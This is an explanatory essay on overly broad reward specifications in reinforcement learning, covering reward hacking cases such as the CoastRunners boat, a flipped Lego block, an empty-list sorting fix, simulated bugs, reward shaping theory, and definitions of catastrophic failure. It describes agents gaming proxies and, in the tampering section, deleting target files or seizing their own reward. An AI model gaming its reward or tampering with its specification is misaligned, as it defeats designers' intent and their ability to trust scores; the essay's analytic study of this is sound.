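# Overly broad reward specifications and the failure criteria they leave out

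## How a reward tells a system what to do

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number, and training adjusts the software so that high numbers come up more often. Any condition that the person writing the scoring rule leaves out has no influence on the training. An overly broad reward specification omits part of what its designer meant by success, so behaviour nobody wanted can earn the highest score. The best-known example comes from a computer game about boats.

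*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a software agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People who play the game try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, and players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing well enough and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

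While it circled, the boat kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way along the track. OpenAI did not report whether the game takes points off for any of this. If it does, the penalty was too small to outweigh the points from circling in the lagoon, so the effect on training was the same as having no penalty. Outside a game, ramming other boats while on fire would be far worse than failing to finish a race, but the score gave that difference too little weight, if any, to change what the boat learned.

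### States, policies and returns

At each moment, CoastRunners is in some state, which includes the positions of the agent's boat and the other boats and which targets are standing. The agent picks an action, such as steering left, and the game moves to a new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, here one play of the game from start to end. The reward function assigns a number to each step, which in CoastRunners was the points the game awarded.

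The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. Many set-ups discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps later is worth about 0.37 of a point now. Most environments involve chance, so one policy can produce many different trajectories, and training raises the average return over them.

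These definitions don't refer to a race. Finishing the course and circling in the lagoon are both policies, and circling has the higher average return.

The boat probably would not have gone in circles on a different track, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning. Giving points for items along a path can encourage an agent to follow it, but if the items reappear after a while, the same points reward the agent for staying where it is. Judging a reward function therefore requires knowing the environment in which it will be used. For this reason, "specification" is best defined broadly, as everything that determines what counts as success in training: the reward function, any tests or graders, the conditions that end a run, and the environment itself.

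### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the one designers write down, and the true reward is the one that would express what they want. In CoastRunners, the proxy was the game score. The true reward would be much higher for a quick finish than for an endless loop, and would presumably include a penalty for fires, but nobody wrote it. Designers usually have only a proxy, because if they had the true reward in a usable form, they would train on it.

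Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described it as an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the spirit of what the designer intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey covering language models and related systems, uses essentially the same definition.

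*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking precisely. It compares two reward functions, a proxy and the true reward, by how each ranks the possible policies. The pair is hackable if some policy B has a higher expected return than another policy A under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. Training that moves a system from A to B then increases its expected proxy return while making its behaviour worse.

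The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, then cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) ranks above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2), so the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. If it is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs. In this example, omissions do no damage as long as the omitted items together are worth no more than any single item included. Leaving out a condition about injuring the occupants fails this test, because an injury matters more than a clean room.

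Skalse and colleagues also proved a much more restrictive result. If the agent may use any policy, including policies that choose at random, then two reward functions are safe from each other in this sense only when one of them is constant, meaning it rates all behaviour as equally good. The proof shows that some pair of policies exists on which the proxy and true reward disagree, but it doesn't establish whether training would ever move from the better policy to the worse one.

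Surprise is a poor test for reward hacking. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that was so unconventional that players thought the operator had made a mistake, as David Silver of DeepMind recalled in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint. The move was at least as unexpected as the boat's behavior in the CoastRunners lagoon, but the designers welcomed it because it helped AlphaGo win, which was what they wanted. The proxy reward nearly matched the true reward in Go, whereas the two differed widely in CoastRunners.

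Goodhart's law, from economics, is the general form of the problem: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure can follow the thing it stands for under ordinary conditions but stop doing so once somebody optimises the measure hard. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office cleaning robot that normally uses more bleach the more it cleans. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

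### Why designers write proxies at all

It would be easy to conclude that designers should just reward what they want. Very often they can't.

Sometimes agents achieve the true goal too rarely to learn from it. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a maze full of monsters and traps and carrying it back to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but if only wins are rewarded, practically every trajectory has a return of zero, and the returns give no basis for preferring one policy to another. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game score, which counts killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues recount that at the 2021 NetHack Challenge, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels, where they repeatedly killed monsters and made no progress towards the amulet.

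In other tasks, the goal is familiar but too hard to state precisely. Most people recognise a suitably polite tone in conversation, but few could write a formula for it. Other goals take too long to check. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a cleaned office might best be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. That would take too long to repeat for every training example, so the designer checks only for visible dirt on the floor. The robot's view is also limited, and if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by blocking its own vision.

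OpenAI drew much the same conclusion from the boat, writing that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants, so people use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. Its post adds that this often works well. Reinforcement learning ordinarily relies on proxies, and the failures stand out among the cases where the proxy was good enough.

### Reward shaping

When a system rarely reaches its goal, designers often keep the reward for reaching it and add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and one risk is that the extra rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward overall.

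Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) show this with a bicycle on a road that has four stops in a row, followed by the goal. Each move between stops loses 1 point, and the move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move between stops in the direction of the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so a trip forward and back earns 1 point. Riding straight from the far end to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. After 107 round trips, the rider has 107 points without having reached the goal, and it can keep adding to them by never going there.

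Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, whose 1998 paper Klassen quotes, trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The repair is to charge for every retreat exactly what the designer pays for the same advance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state looks. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

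F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On Klassen's road, the four stops get potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also gets 9, with no discounting (γ = 1). A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 1 + 3 = 4. The round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did without a bonus.

In the sum of the discounted bonuses along a trajectory of T steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode, all trajectories that start in the same state and run to such an ending get the same total bonus, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, even if the potential is a bad guess. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this zero-potential condition for tasks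 of finite length. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy rank best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Many rewards in use have no such protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which deals with reward functions that language models generate, acknowledges that its own rewards fall outside the theorem. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once may change which trajectory earns the most reward. A bonus at every step is worse, since it can make a longer run earn more than one that finishes the task.

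The theorem is also limited to the best policy at the end of learning, and doesn't cover how the agent behaves while it learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this on a small grid where an agent must cross a line of lava through a single gap, and where a step into the lava ends the episode. With a potential based on distance to the goal, every ordinary square has a negative potential, but lava must have a potential of zero because it ends the episode, so stepping into it earns a bonus. Halfway along the path, that bonus is about +0.5, compared with about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode the bonuses even out, and dying never benefits the agent. Early in training, though, the agent is still close to random and learns from single steps, and a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled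 the deaths in lava during that period. Agents did worse at the task itself when they were trained without the theorem's guarantee, using a bonus for every step towards the goal and no penalty for moving away. None of those 20 runs learned to cross.

Potential-based shaping also cannot supply a criterion that the original reward lacks. If OpenAI had added a potential-based bonus for progress around the course to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing the race, because the theorem shows that such a bonus preserves the score's original ranking, including its mistakes.

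## What makes a reward specification too broad

When a specification lacks a criterion, more behaviour can satisfy it. A little set notation makes this exact. Start from all the trajectories that are possible in an environment. An outcome criterion is a yes-or-no condition on a trajectory, such as "the red block ends up on the blue block" or "nobody gets hurt", and it rules out every trajectory that fails it. Write C₁ for the set of trajectories that meet the first written criterion, C₂ for the second, and so on. The specification accepts the trajectories that meet all n criteria at once:

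A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

The intended set, W, contains the trajectories that meet every criterion the designer would insist on, written down or not. A specification is too broad when a missing criterion lets trajectories outside W into the accepted set, A. Those trajectories are the degenerate solutions.

Removing a condition from the list never shrinks A, the set of accepted trajectories. A trajectory that met all n conditions still meets the remaining n − 1, and trajectories that failed only the removed condition are now accepted too. Sometimes no trajectories are added, because the other conditions or the environment already exclude them. For example, removing a speed limit of 10 km/h changes nothing for a delivery robot whose top speed is 6 km/h.

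A missing criterion also tends to make the specification easier to satisfy. Suppose each trajectory takes some amount of effort or training time. Deleting a criterion keeps every trajectory that was already accepted and may add others, so the minimum effort or time needed either falls or stays the same. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) write in *Specification gaming*, a post on DeepMind's blog, that designers easily miss a criterion, which makes the specification too broad and "potentially easier to satisfy with a degenerate solution". "Potentially" is right, since the newly accepted behaviour may be harder to produce than the intended kind.

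Most reward functions output a number rather than a yes or no, so the definition needs a pass mark. A natural choice is the return of a run that goes as the designer intended, with any run that earns at least as much counted as accepted. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon passes easily. The argument about deleting criteria still works if each criterion is a deduction for violating it. Removing a deduction doesn't change the pass mark, because the intended run violates no criteria, but it raises the return of runs that violate the deleted one.

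This gives only a partial ranking. Removing a criterion from a list leaves it at least as broad as before, but if two lists each lack a different criterion, neither accepted set may contain the other. The definition also does not measure harm. A misplaced toy brick and an injured bystander each count as one unwanted outcome, so severity has to be measured separately.

### Stacking one brick on another

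Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the idea with a simulated robot arm whose task was to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The agent earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over so that its bottom face pointed upwards, rather than picking it up and placing it precisely, which is fairly difficult.

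If the two blocks are the same size, turning the red block upside down on the table earns as much reward as stacking it on the blue one. In both cases, its bottom face is one block-height above the table.

According to the post, the reward specification is missing two criteria: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top face of the blue block. The table below applies all the criteria to four ways an episode might end.

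| How the episode ends | Bottom face is high | Arm has let go | Right way up | Aligned with the blue block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red block stacked on blue | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Red block crooked on top of blue | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Red block upside down on the table | yes | yes | no | no |
| Red block held in the air | yes | no | yes | no |

If height is the only criterion, all four endings pass, and each further column rules out one of them. A criterion can also be worded too broadly. If "aligned" meant only "at the same height", an upside-down red block next to the blue one would count as aligned, and only the "right way up" criterion would exclude it.

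In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 7.5 seconds (150 steps of 50 milliseconds). When they rewarded only the finished stack, the agent made no progress on the full task, so they added shaping rewards for the intermediate stages.

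| Stage | What the reward function checked | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |

The version that eventually worked also had graded rewards based on distance. These rose from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick, and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the grasped brick approached its place on the other brick.

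Popov and colleagues tested for a grasp by measuring the brick's height, without checking the fingers. They assumed that a brick could only be 3 cm up if the arm was holding it, so a separate criterion for the grip would have been redundant. This assumption depended on measuring the height at the right place. While designing the reward, they calculated it from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

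The blog post and the paper describe the same behaviour and both identify height as the flaw in the reward. In the post, height measures stacking, whereas in the paper it measured grasping and stacking had a separate reward. The paper is the better authority on what happened because Popov and colleagues built the reward themselves, and the post's version is best read as a simplified illustration.

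The grasp criterion was certainly too broad, because it accepted a brick that the arm wasn't holding. It is less clear that the whole reward was too broad. The returns in the paper show that the agent received reward at every step, and policies with an average return above 100 reliably completed the stack. An agent that flipped the brick immediately and then collected 0.25 at each of the 150 steps would have earned 37.5. Even with the graded reward at its maximum of 0.5 throughout, it would have earned 75. If these values applied when the flipping appeared, stacking still earned more reward, and the agent had got stuck on a worse policy that was easier to find.

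Popov and colleagues mention two other failures from the same design work. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. Here too the grasp criterion was too broad, because it required the brick to be lifted but didn't require that the arm be able to place it. In the other, the agent didn't stack the bricks because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. That specification needed a reward to cover the interval, but it wasn't missing an outcome criterion.

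The final policies completed the stack from 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starts. Training also worked with a reward given only for a finished stack, so that flipping a brick earned nothing, when practice episodes started partway along successful runs. Those starts let the agent reach the goal often enough to learn from it.

### A sorting program that returned nothing

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, an evolutionary tool for repairing software, on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. GenProg makes altered copies of a program, runs them against a set of tests, and produces more offspring from the copies that pass more tests. Here the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in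 order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

A list is in order if no number in it is larger than the next one. The empty list passes because it has no pair of numbers that could break this rule. A list with a single number passes for the same reason, and 7, 7, 7 passes whatever the input was.

Sorting therefore needs another criterion, that the output has the same elements as the input, and this takes some care to write. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3. If the output only has to be in order and have the same length, the empty list fails but 7, 7, 7 passes. If the same values must also occur in both lists, 7, 7, 7 fails but 1, 1, 3 passes. If each value must occur exactly as often as in the input, only 1, 3, 3 passes. The ordering criterion is still necessary, because the unsorted input meets the new one.

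Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind. A programmer fixing a sorting routine knows that the numbers should still be there afterwards, so a test for order catches most of the mistakes that people make. GenProg searched for repairs without this background knowledge.

The collection also describes a case similar to the Lego flip. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. To exclude these, he instead scored how far from the ground the block that started lowest travelled. The creatures then evolved a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Some scored nearly ten times better than before. Neither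 scoring rule required a creature to push its whole body upwards, which is most of what people mean by jumping.

### Faults that resemble breadth

Unwanted behaviour can reach the pass mark without any criterion being absent, and the remedy then differs.

A reward can include everything that matters but give some of it the wrong weight. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this misweighting. In their example, a traffic controller's true reward counts both commuting time and acceleration, which adds to carbon emissions. A misweighted proxy counts both but penalizes acceleration too little. They built nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks and checked whether agents trained on each proxy scored worse on the true reward. Five of the nine proxies led to worse behaviour, but only one of the four misweighted ones did.

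One of the five proxies left out a criterion entirely. In a simulated epidemic, an agent set the strictness of social distancing, and its reward covered public health and the economy but not political cost. Larger models tightened the rules early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. However, the rules were strict when the public could see little sign of infection, and the true reward penalized this.

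Nine proxies are too few to show that omissions are generally worse than wrong weights. One of the misweighted proxies that Pan and colleagues counted as harmless, in an Atari game, also lowered the true reward when training ran longer. The two faults are also hard to separate, because too small a weight can have the same effect as an omission, as with the boat's crashes in CoastRunners. Pan and colleagues treat "wrong scope" as a separate category, but it fits the definition of breadth. For example, a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. The missing criterion is that traffic on local streets keeps moving.

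Shaping bonuses can be harmful even when the criterion for the goal is complete. If they give an agent an incentive to ride a bicycle in circles, correcting the bonuses removes that incentive, but describing the goal in more detail does not.

Tampering is different because the agent's actions can change which outcomes the specification accepts. Krakovna and colleagues note that every specification exists physically somewhere, as code on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the real world may be able to change it. Their hypothetical traffic system could satisfy its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. A very advanced system might take over its computer and set its own reward to a high value. A simple version of tampering has already occurred in one set of experiments with GenProg, where the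 score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and all the others. The practical remedy is to put the files out of the program's reach, although one could also describe the failure as a missing criterion, "leave the target files alone".

An agent can also learn the wrong goal or rule from a correct reward. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded simulated agents for eating food and punished them for eating poison. The researchers changed which objects were edible in every generation so that the agents would have to learn within their lifetimes, but they always presented food and poison alternately. Networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. These agents ate the food and left the poison during training, but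 their rule would fail as soon as the order changed. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order. An extra criterion about what to eat would not have helped, because the reward already ranked the meals correctly.

A specification is too narrow when W contains behaviour that A excludes. Coding tests that reject correct programs have this fault. In robotics, researchers who train a simulated humanoid to walk often end the episode when its torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time on robots that have fallen over. Dharna and colleagues report that Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this cut-off to see what other ways of moving would turn up. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground. The cut-off had excluded a working solution if the goal is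 to cover distance, but removing it made the specification too broad if the goal is to walk. A specification can have both faults when one criterion is too strict and another is missing.

### The same reward in different environments

As the lagoon in CoastRunners suggests, a reward function can be adequate in one environment and too broad in another. This is because the set A contains only trajectories that are possible in the given environment.

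Peter Whidden used an overly broad reward when he trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for reaching a game screen that didn't closely match any it had seen before, according to his account in Dharna and colleagues. The reward worked in the starting room, where the agent had to leave to see something new. Outdoors, the agent settled in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and walking characters. The animation kept producing new screens, so the agent could earn reward without reaching new places. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

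Errors in a simulator can also make a reward specification too broad. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that, while learning to walk, hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A reward for forward progress might be adequate with accurate physics, where that movement may be impossible, but it was too broad in this simulator. Real environments can also differ from what the designer assumed. A system for directing traffic might depend on the routing software having no security flaws, and Krakovna and colleagues think designers usually make such assumptions without having considered them.

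Whether a reward specification is too broad depends partly on the environment, so a designer can fix the problem by changing the environment and leaving the reward alone. For this reason, Dharna and colleagues treat flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments as overlapping categories. Good behaviour in one environment is also weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Even within one environment, breadth depends on all the behaviour possible there, including behaviour no agent has yet found. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so a specification can be too broad for years before anyone notices.

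### Degenerate solutions and welcome surprises

AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol was unconventional because it was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board, and players learn to make this kind of move on the third or fourth. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and the flipped Lego block at the other, and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

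Originality doesn't separate them any better than surprise does. Lehman and colleagues adopt a standard definition of creativity that requires something to be both original and effective. Flipping the block was original, and it was effective at earning the reward. It fails the definition only if "effective" means achieving the outcome the designer wanted, which again requires deciding what belongs in W.

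An unexpected solution is welcome if it only contradicts people's beliefs about the best method, and degenerate if it violates a condition on the outcome. The difference is clear in Go, because the rules define which moves are legal and who has won. The convention about the third and fourth lines was only a belief about how to win, and it was mistaken in that position. In block stacking, the requirement that the block be the right way up and on top of the other block is a condition on the outcome, because that is what the designer meant by stacking.

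The definition risks being circular. If W is whatever the designer approves of on seeing it, the definition can't be wrong and gives no guidance beforehand. It has more content if the designer must name the condition that the behaviour violates and would have agreed to that condition before training. "The block must be on top of the other one" passes this test easily. Other cases will remain open, because people can want different things from the same system. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms may not mind if an agent gets its score through a loophole, since the aim is to learn how well the algorithm maximises a given objective. Somebody who wants the game played properly would consider the same behaviour a failure.

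It can also be hard to tell whether a convention is only a belief about method or protects something. Researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. Their first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, to the physicists' amazement. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, recalled in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that it had used coils intended for a different purpose. Human engineers would have avoided those coils, and if they had done so only out of habit, the result would have resembled Move 37. But using the coils put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new, but asked the team never to use it again because they feared it would eventually break the machine. The team retrained the controller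 without access to those coils, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

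## How criteria for severe failure go missing

A specification's breadth is the number of unwanted behaviours it accepts, and severity is the harm that one of those behaviours does. Severity can be high even when breadth is small. The first tokamak controller had a single fault, but the physicists feared that it would eventually break the reactor. The test that let GenProg return an empty list accepted an unlimited number of wrong answers, none of which would have hurt anybody.

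*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) says that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically stop them by changing the objective. This is weak evidence about severe failures because many of the examples come from games and simulators, where a crash does no harm.

### Grading the harm

Researchers usually judge a reinforcement-learning agent against the best possible policy. That standard puts a robot that makes 12 deliveries when it could have made 15 in the same category as a robot that runs somebody over, since both fall short of it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, also rejects the worst possible policy as a standard. A capable and malicious agent would choose that policy, whereas the usual concern is about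 a system that does damage while pursuing some other goal. People who cut down a rainforest harm its animals without trying to, and would harm them far more if that were their goal.

The paper uses two other reference values. Baseline value is the expected return, under the true reward, if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. Performance below this value is detrimental, meaning that the agent has made things worse. Orthogonal value is the expected return of a trajectory that has no connection with what people want, such as a world in a random arrangement. Formally, this trajectory comes from the simplest probability distribution independent of the true reward, where "simplest" means describable by the shortest computer program.

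Orthogonal value is normally far below baseline value because the actual world is not a random arrangement. People have spent a long time changing it to suit themselves, and they continue to do so. Evolution has also fitted people to the world, so that they want oxygen and live where there is some. The definition grades an agent by how much of the gap between the two values it wipes out. For a number η between 0 and 1, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

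V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥),

where V∅ is the baseline value and V⊥ is the orthogonal value.

A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things slightly worse than if nobody had switched it on, so its performance is detrimental. But it undoes almost none of what people have built up, so it meets the definition only when η is very close to zero.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the two reference values for a 48-by-48 grid. The reward is high near one randomly placed square and low near another. Past human activity has brought the starting position fairly close to the good square, and the position tends to move closer still if nobody deploys an agent. A trajectory unrelated to the two squares is as likely to be near the bad one as the good one, so the orthogonal value is exactly 0. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable start and 3.7 from later improvement. An agent achieving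 7.7 would resemble the robot with the vase, with an η of about 0.01. An agent achieving 3.9 would have eliminated half the difference between the baseline and orthogonal values.

The paper acknowledges that it isn't clear anyone would call a path through this grid a catastrophe, so it turns to Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. In its example, a designer has long worked towards an ideal city and detests certain other cities, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. Suppose a program filled each of a billion cells at random with one of 440 types of block. The result would almost certainly contain no houses or parks, which would be a disaster for a designer who already had a city. It would almost certainly contain no spider buildings either, so it would be far better than the worst case. A Python program for this random filling needs only 12 symbols,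 apart from some standard opening and closing code. Marklund and colleagues think it very unlikely that so short a program could describe a city worth having.

That last step is an informal argument, and the definition has other limits. It makes sense only where baseline value exceeds orthogonal value, which can fail in contrived cases where human activity makes things worse. It also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological. V is also an average over all possible outcomes, so an agent that has a 1 percent chance of eliminating the whole gap and otherwise changes nothing scores the same as an agent that is certain to eliminate a hundredth of it.

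Measuring failures on a scale from the present world to a random one also sets the bar too high for most practical purposes. A delivery robot that kills a pedestrian scores close to zero, much like an agent that breaks a vase. A severe failure is better defined as one whose harm outweighs anything the agent could achieve by doing its task, so the owner would have done better to leave it switched off. A severe failure criterion is a condition that rules out such a failure, for example "nobody gets injured".

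### Liveness and safety

Computer scientists have long separated requirements that something happen from requirements that something never happen. Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) named them liveness and safety properties, because proofs of the two kinds need quite different techniques. For a sorting program, "it eventually stops" is a liveness property and "it never stops with a wrong answer" is a safety property. A program that runs forever satisfies the safety property. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

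Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction between safety and liveness properties in *Defining Liveness*. When a run violates a safety property, the violation happens at an identifiable point, and no continuation can undo it. With a liveness property, some continuation can still satisfy it however badly the run has begun. For example, "the robot eventually arrives" can still come true after the robot has knocked down a pedestrian, if it drives on. A reward that depends only on arrival therefore can't rule out any harm that leaves the robot able to arrive.

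Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. If L contains the runs that reach the customer and S contains the runs in which nobody gets hurt, a designer who wants deliveries without injuries wants L ∩ S. If the reward is only for reaching the customer, every run in L earns it, including those in which someone gets hurt.

A specification is also inadequate if it leaves out liveness, the requirement that the robot reach its target. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can typically stay safe by never moving. They also show that a designer can't check safety and liveness separately. From some positions, a robot could reach its target or stay safe indefinitely, but not both, because each needs different steering.

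Deadlines make the distinction between liveness and safety slightly less clear. "Arrive within 20 steps" is strictly a safety property, because a run that reaches step 20 without arriving has violated it, whatever happens later. Most training episodes have a time limit, so the terms apply only loosely in reinforcement learning. Liveness refers to what the agent should achieve, and safety to what it should avoid.

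Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for failures into a single sum, so enough success can offset a failure. The penalty for a severe failure can be missing from this sum, too small, or based on a poor measurement. When failure ends the episode, the penalty can also be smaller than the later penalties the agent avoids by failing.

### Failures that nobody mentions

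Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. They write that a designer who specifies such an objective "implicitly expresses indifference" about the rest of the room. The designer may care a great deal about the vase, but the reward is the same whether or not it falls, so even a tiny saving of time is enough to favor knocking it over.

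When a reward leaves out a variable, the system may push that variable to an extreme. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. This happens when an omitted variable affects one that counts. Suppose a delivery robot saves a little time for every centimetre closer it passes to pedestrians. If the reward has no term for clearance, the robot scores best with the smallest clearance that still lets it get past. Russell was right to say "often", because the reward doesn't favour extreme values of omitted variables that have no effect on delivery time.

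Amodei and colleagues point out that a penalty for breaking the vase would not cover other damage the robot might do, such as shorting out electrical sockets or damaging walls, and that it may not be feasible to list every such harm. People also forget things that are absent from the training environment. Lavaland is a test world based on this premise, in which the designer never mentions lava because the training maps contain none.

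Marklund and colleagues make the same point about rewards in general. A designer can typically patch a particular failure after identifying it, but there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. Patching afterwards is workable when the failures are harmless. When Krcah saw his jumping creatures grow into towers, he changed the score and ran the experiment again. But the first example of a severe failure may be the injury that the missing criterion should have prevented.

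Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people want. The same reasoning explains why baseline value normally exceeds orthogonal value. If this reasoning is right, the changes that a reward function ignores will do more harm than good, even if they have nothing to do with the agent's goal.

### Failures priced too low

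Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per delivery. If it drives carefully, it makes 10 deliveries an hour and hits nothing. If it drives fast, it makes 15 deliveries an hour but averages 0.3 collisions. If each collision loses the robot c points, driving fast earns 15 − 0.3c points an hour, compared with 10 for driving carefully. Driving fast therefore earns more whenever c is below 5 ÷ 0.3, or about 16.7 points.

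| Points lost per collision | Value of a fast hour | Value of a careful hour | Policy with the higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 | fast |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | fast |
| 16.7 | 10 | 10 | equal |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | careful |
| 1,000 | −285 | 10 | careful |

If a collision does as much harm as 1,000 deliveries do good, an hour of fast driving is worth −285 points, far worse than having no robot. If the designer includes a collision penalty but sets it at 10, fast driving still has the higher return, even though each hour of it is actually worth 295 points less than an hour of careful driving.

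To favour the careful policy, the penalty per failure must exceed the extra reward from the risky policy divided by the extra failures it causes. This break-even penalty changes whenever either quantity does. If a new motor let the fast robot make 20 deliveries an hour with the same 0.3 collisions, the break-even penalty would double to 33.3. A penalty of 20, which was enough to favour careful driving with the old motor, would then be too small.

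A designer can also set a penalty too low by basing it on a typical collision. Suppose 99 collisions in 100 only scrape a kerb and each warrants a penalty of 1 point, while the remaining one injures somebody and warrants 100,000. The average penalty should then be about 1,001 points. A penalty of 1 would be about a thousand times lower than this average, even though it is right for nearly every collision.

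A high penalty can also stop the robot from driving at all. If even careful driving caused 0.02 collisions an hour, then at 1,000 points per collision, a careful hour that earned 10 points would lose 20, for a total of −10, and the best policy would be to stay parked. That might be the correct conclusion, but a designer who needs the robot to move has a reason to lower the penalty until it does, and may lower it below the break-even point for fast driving. Published rewards for self-driving cars also assign a number to collisions, so the same arithmetic applies to them.

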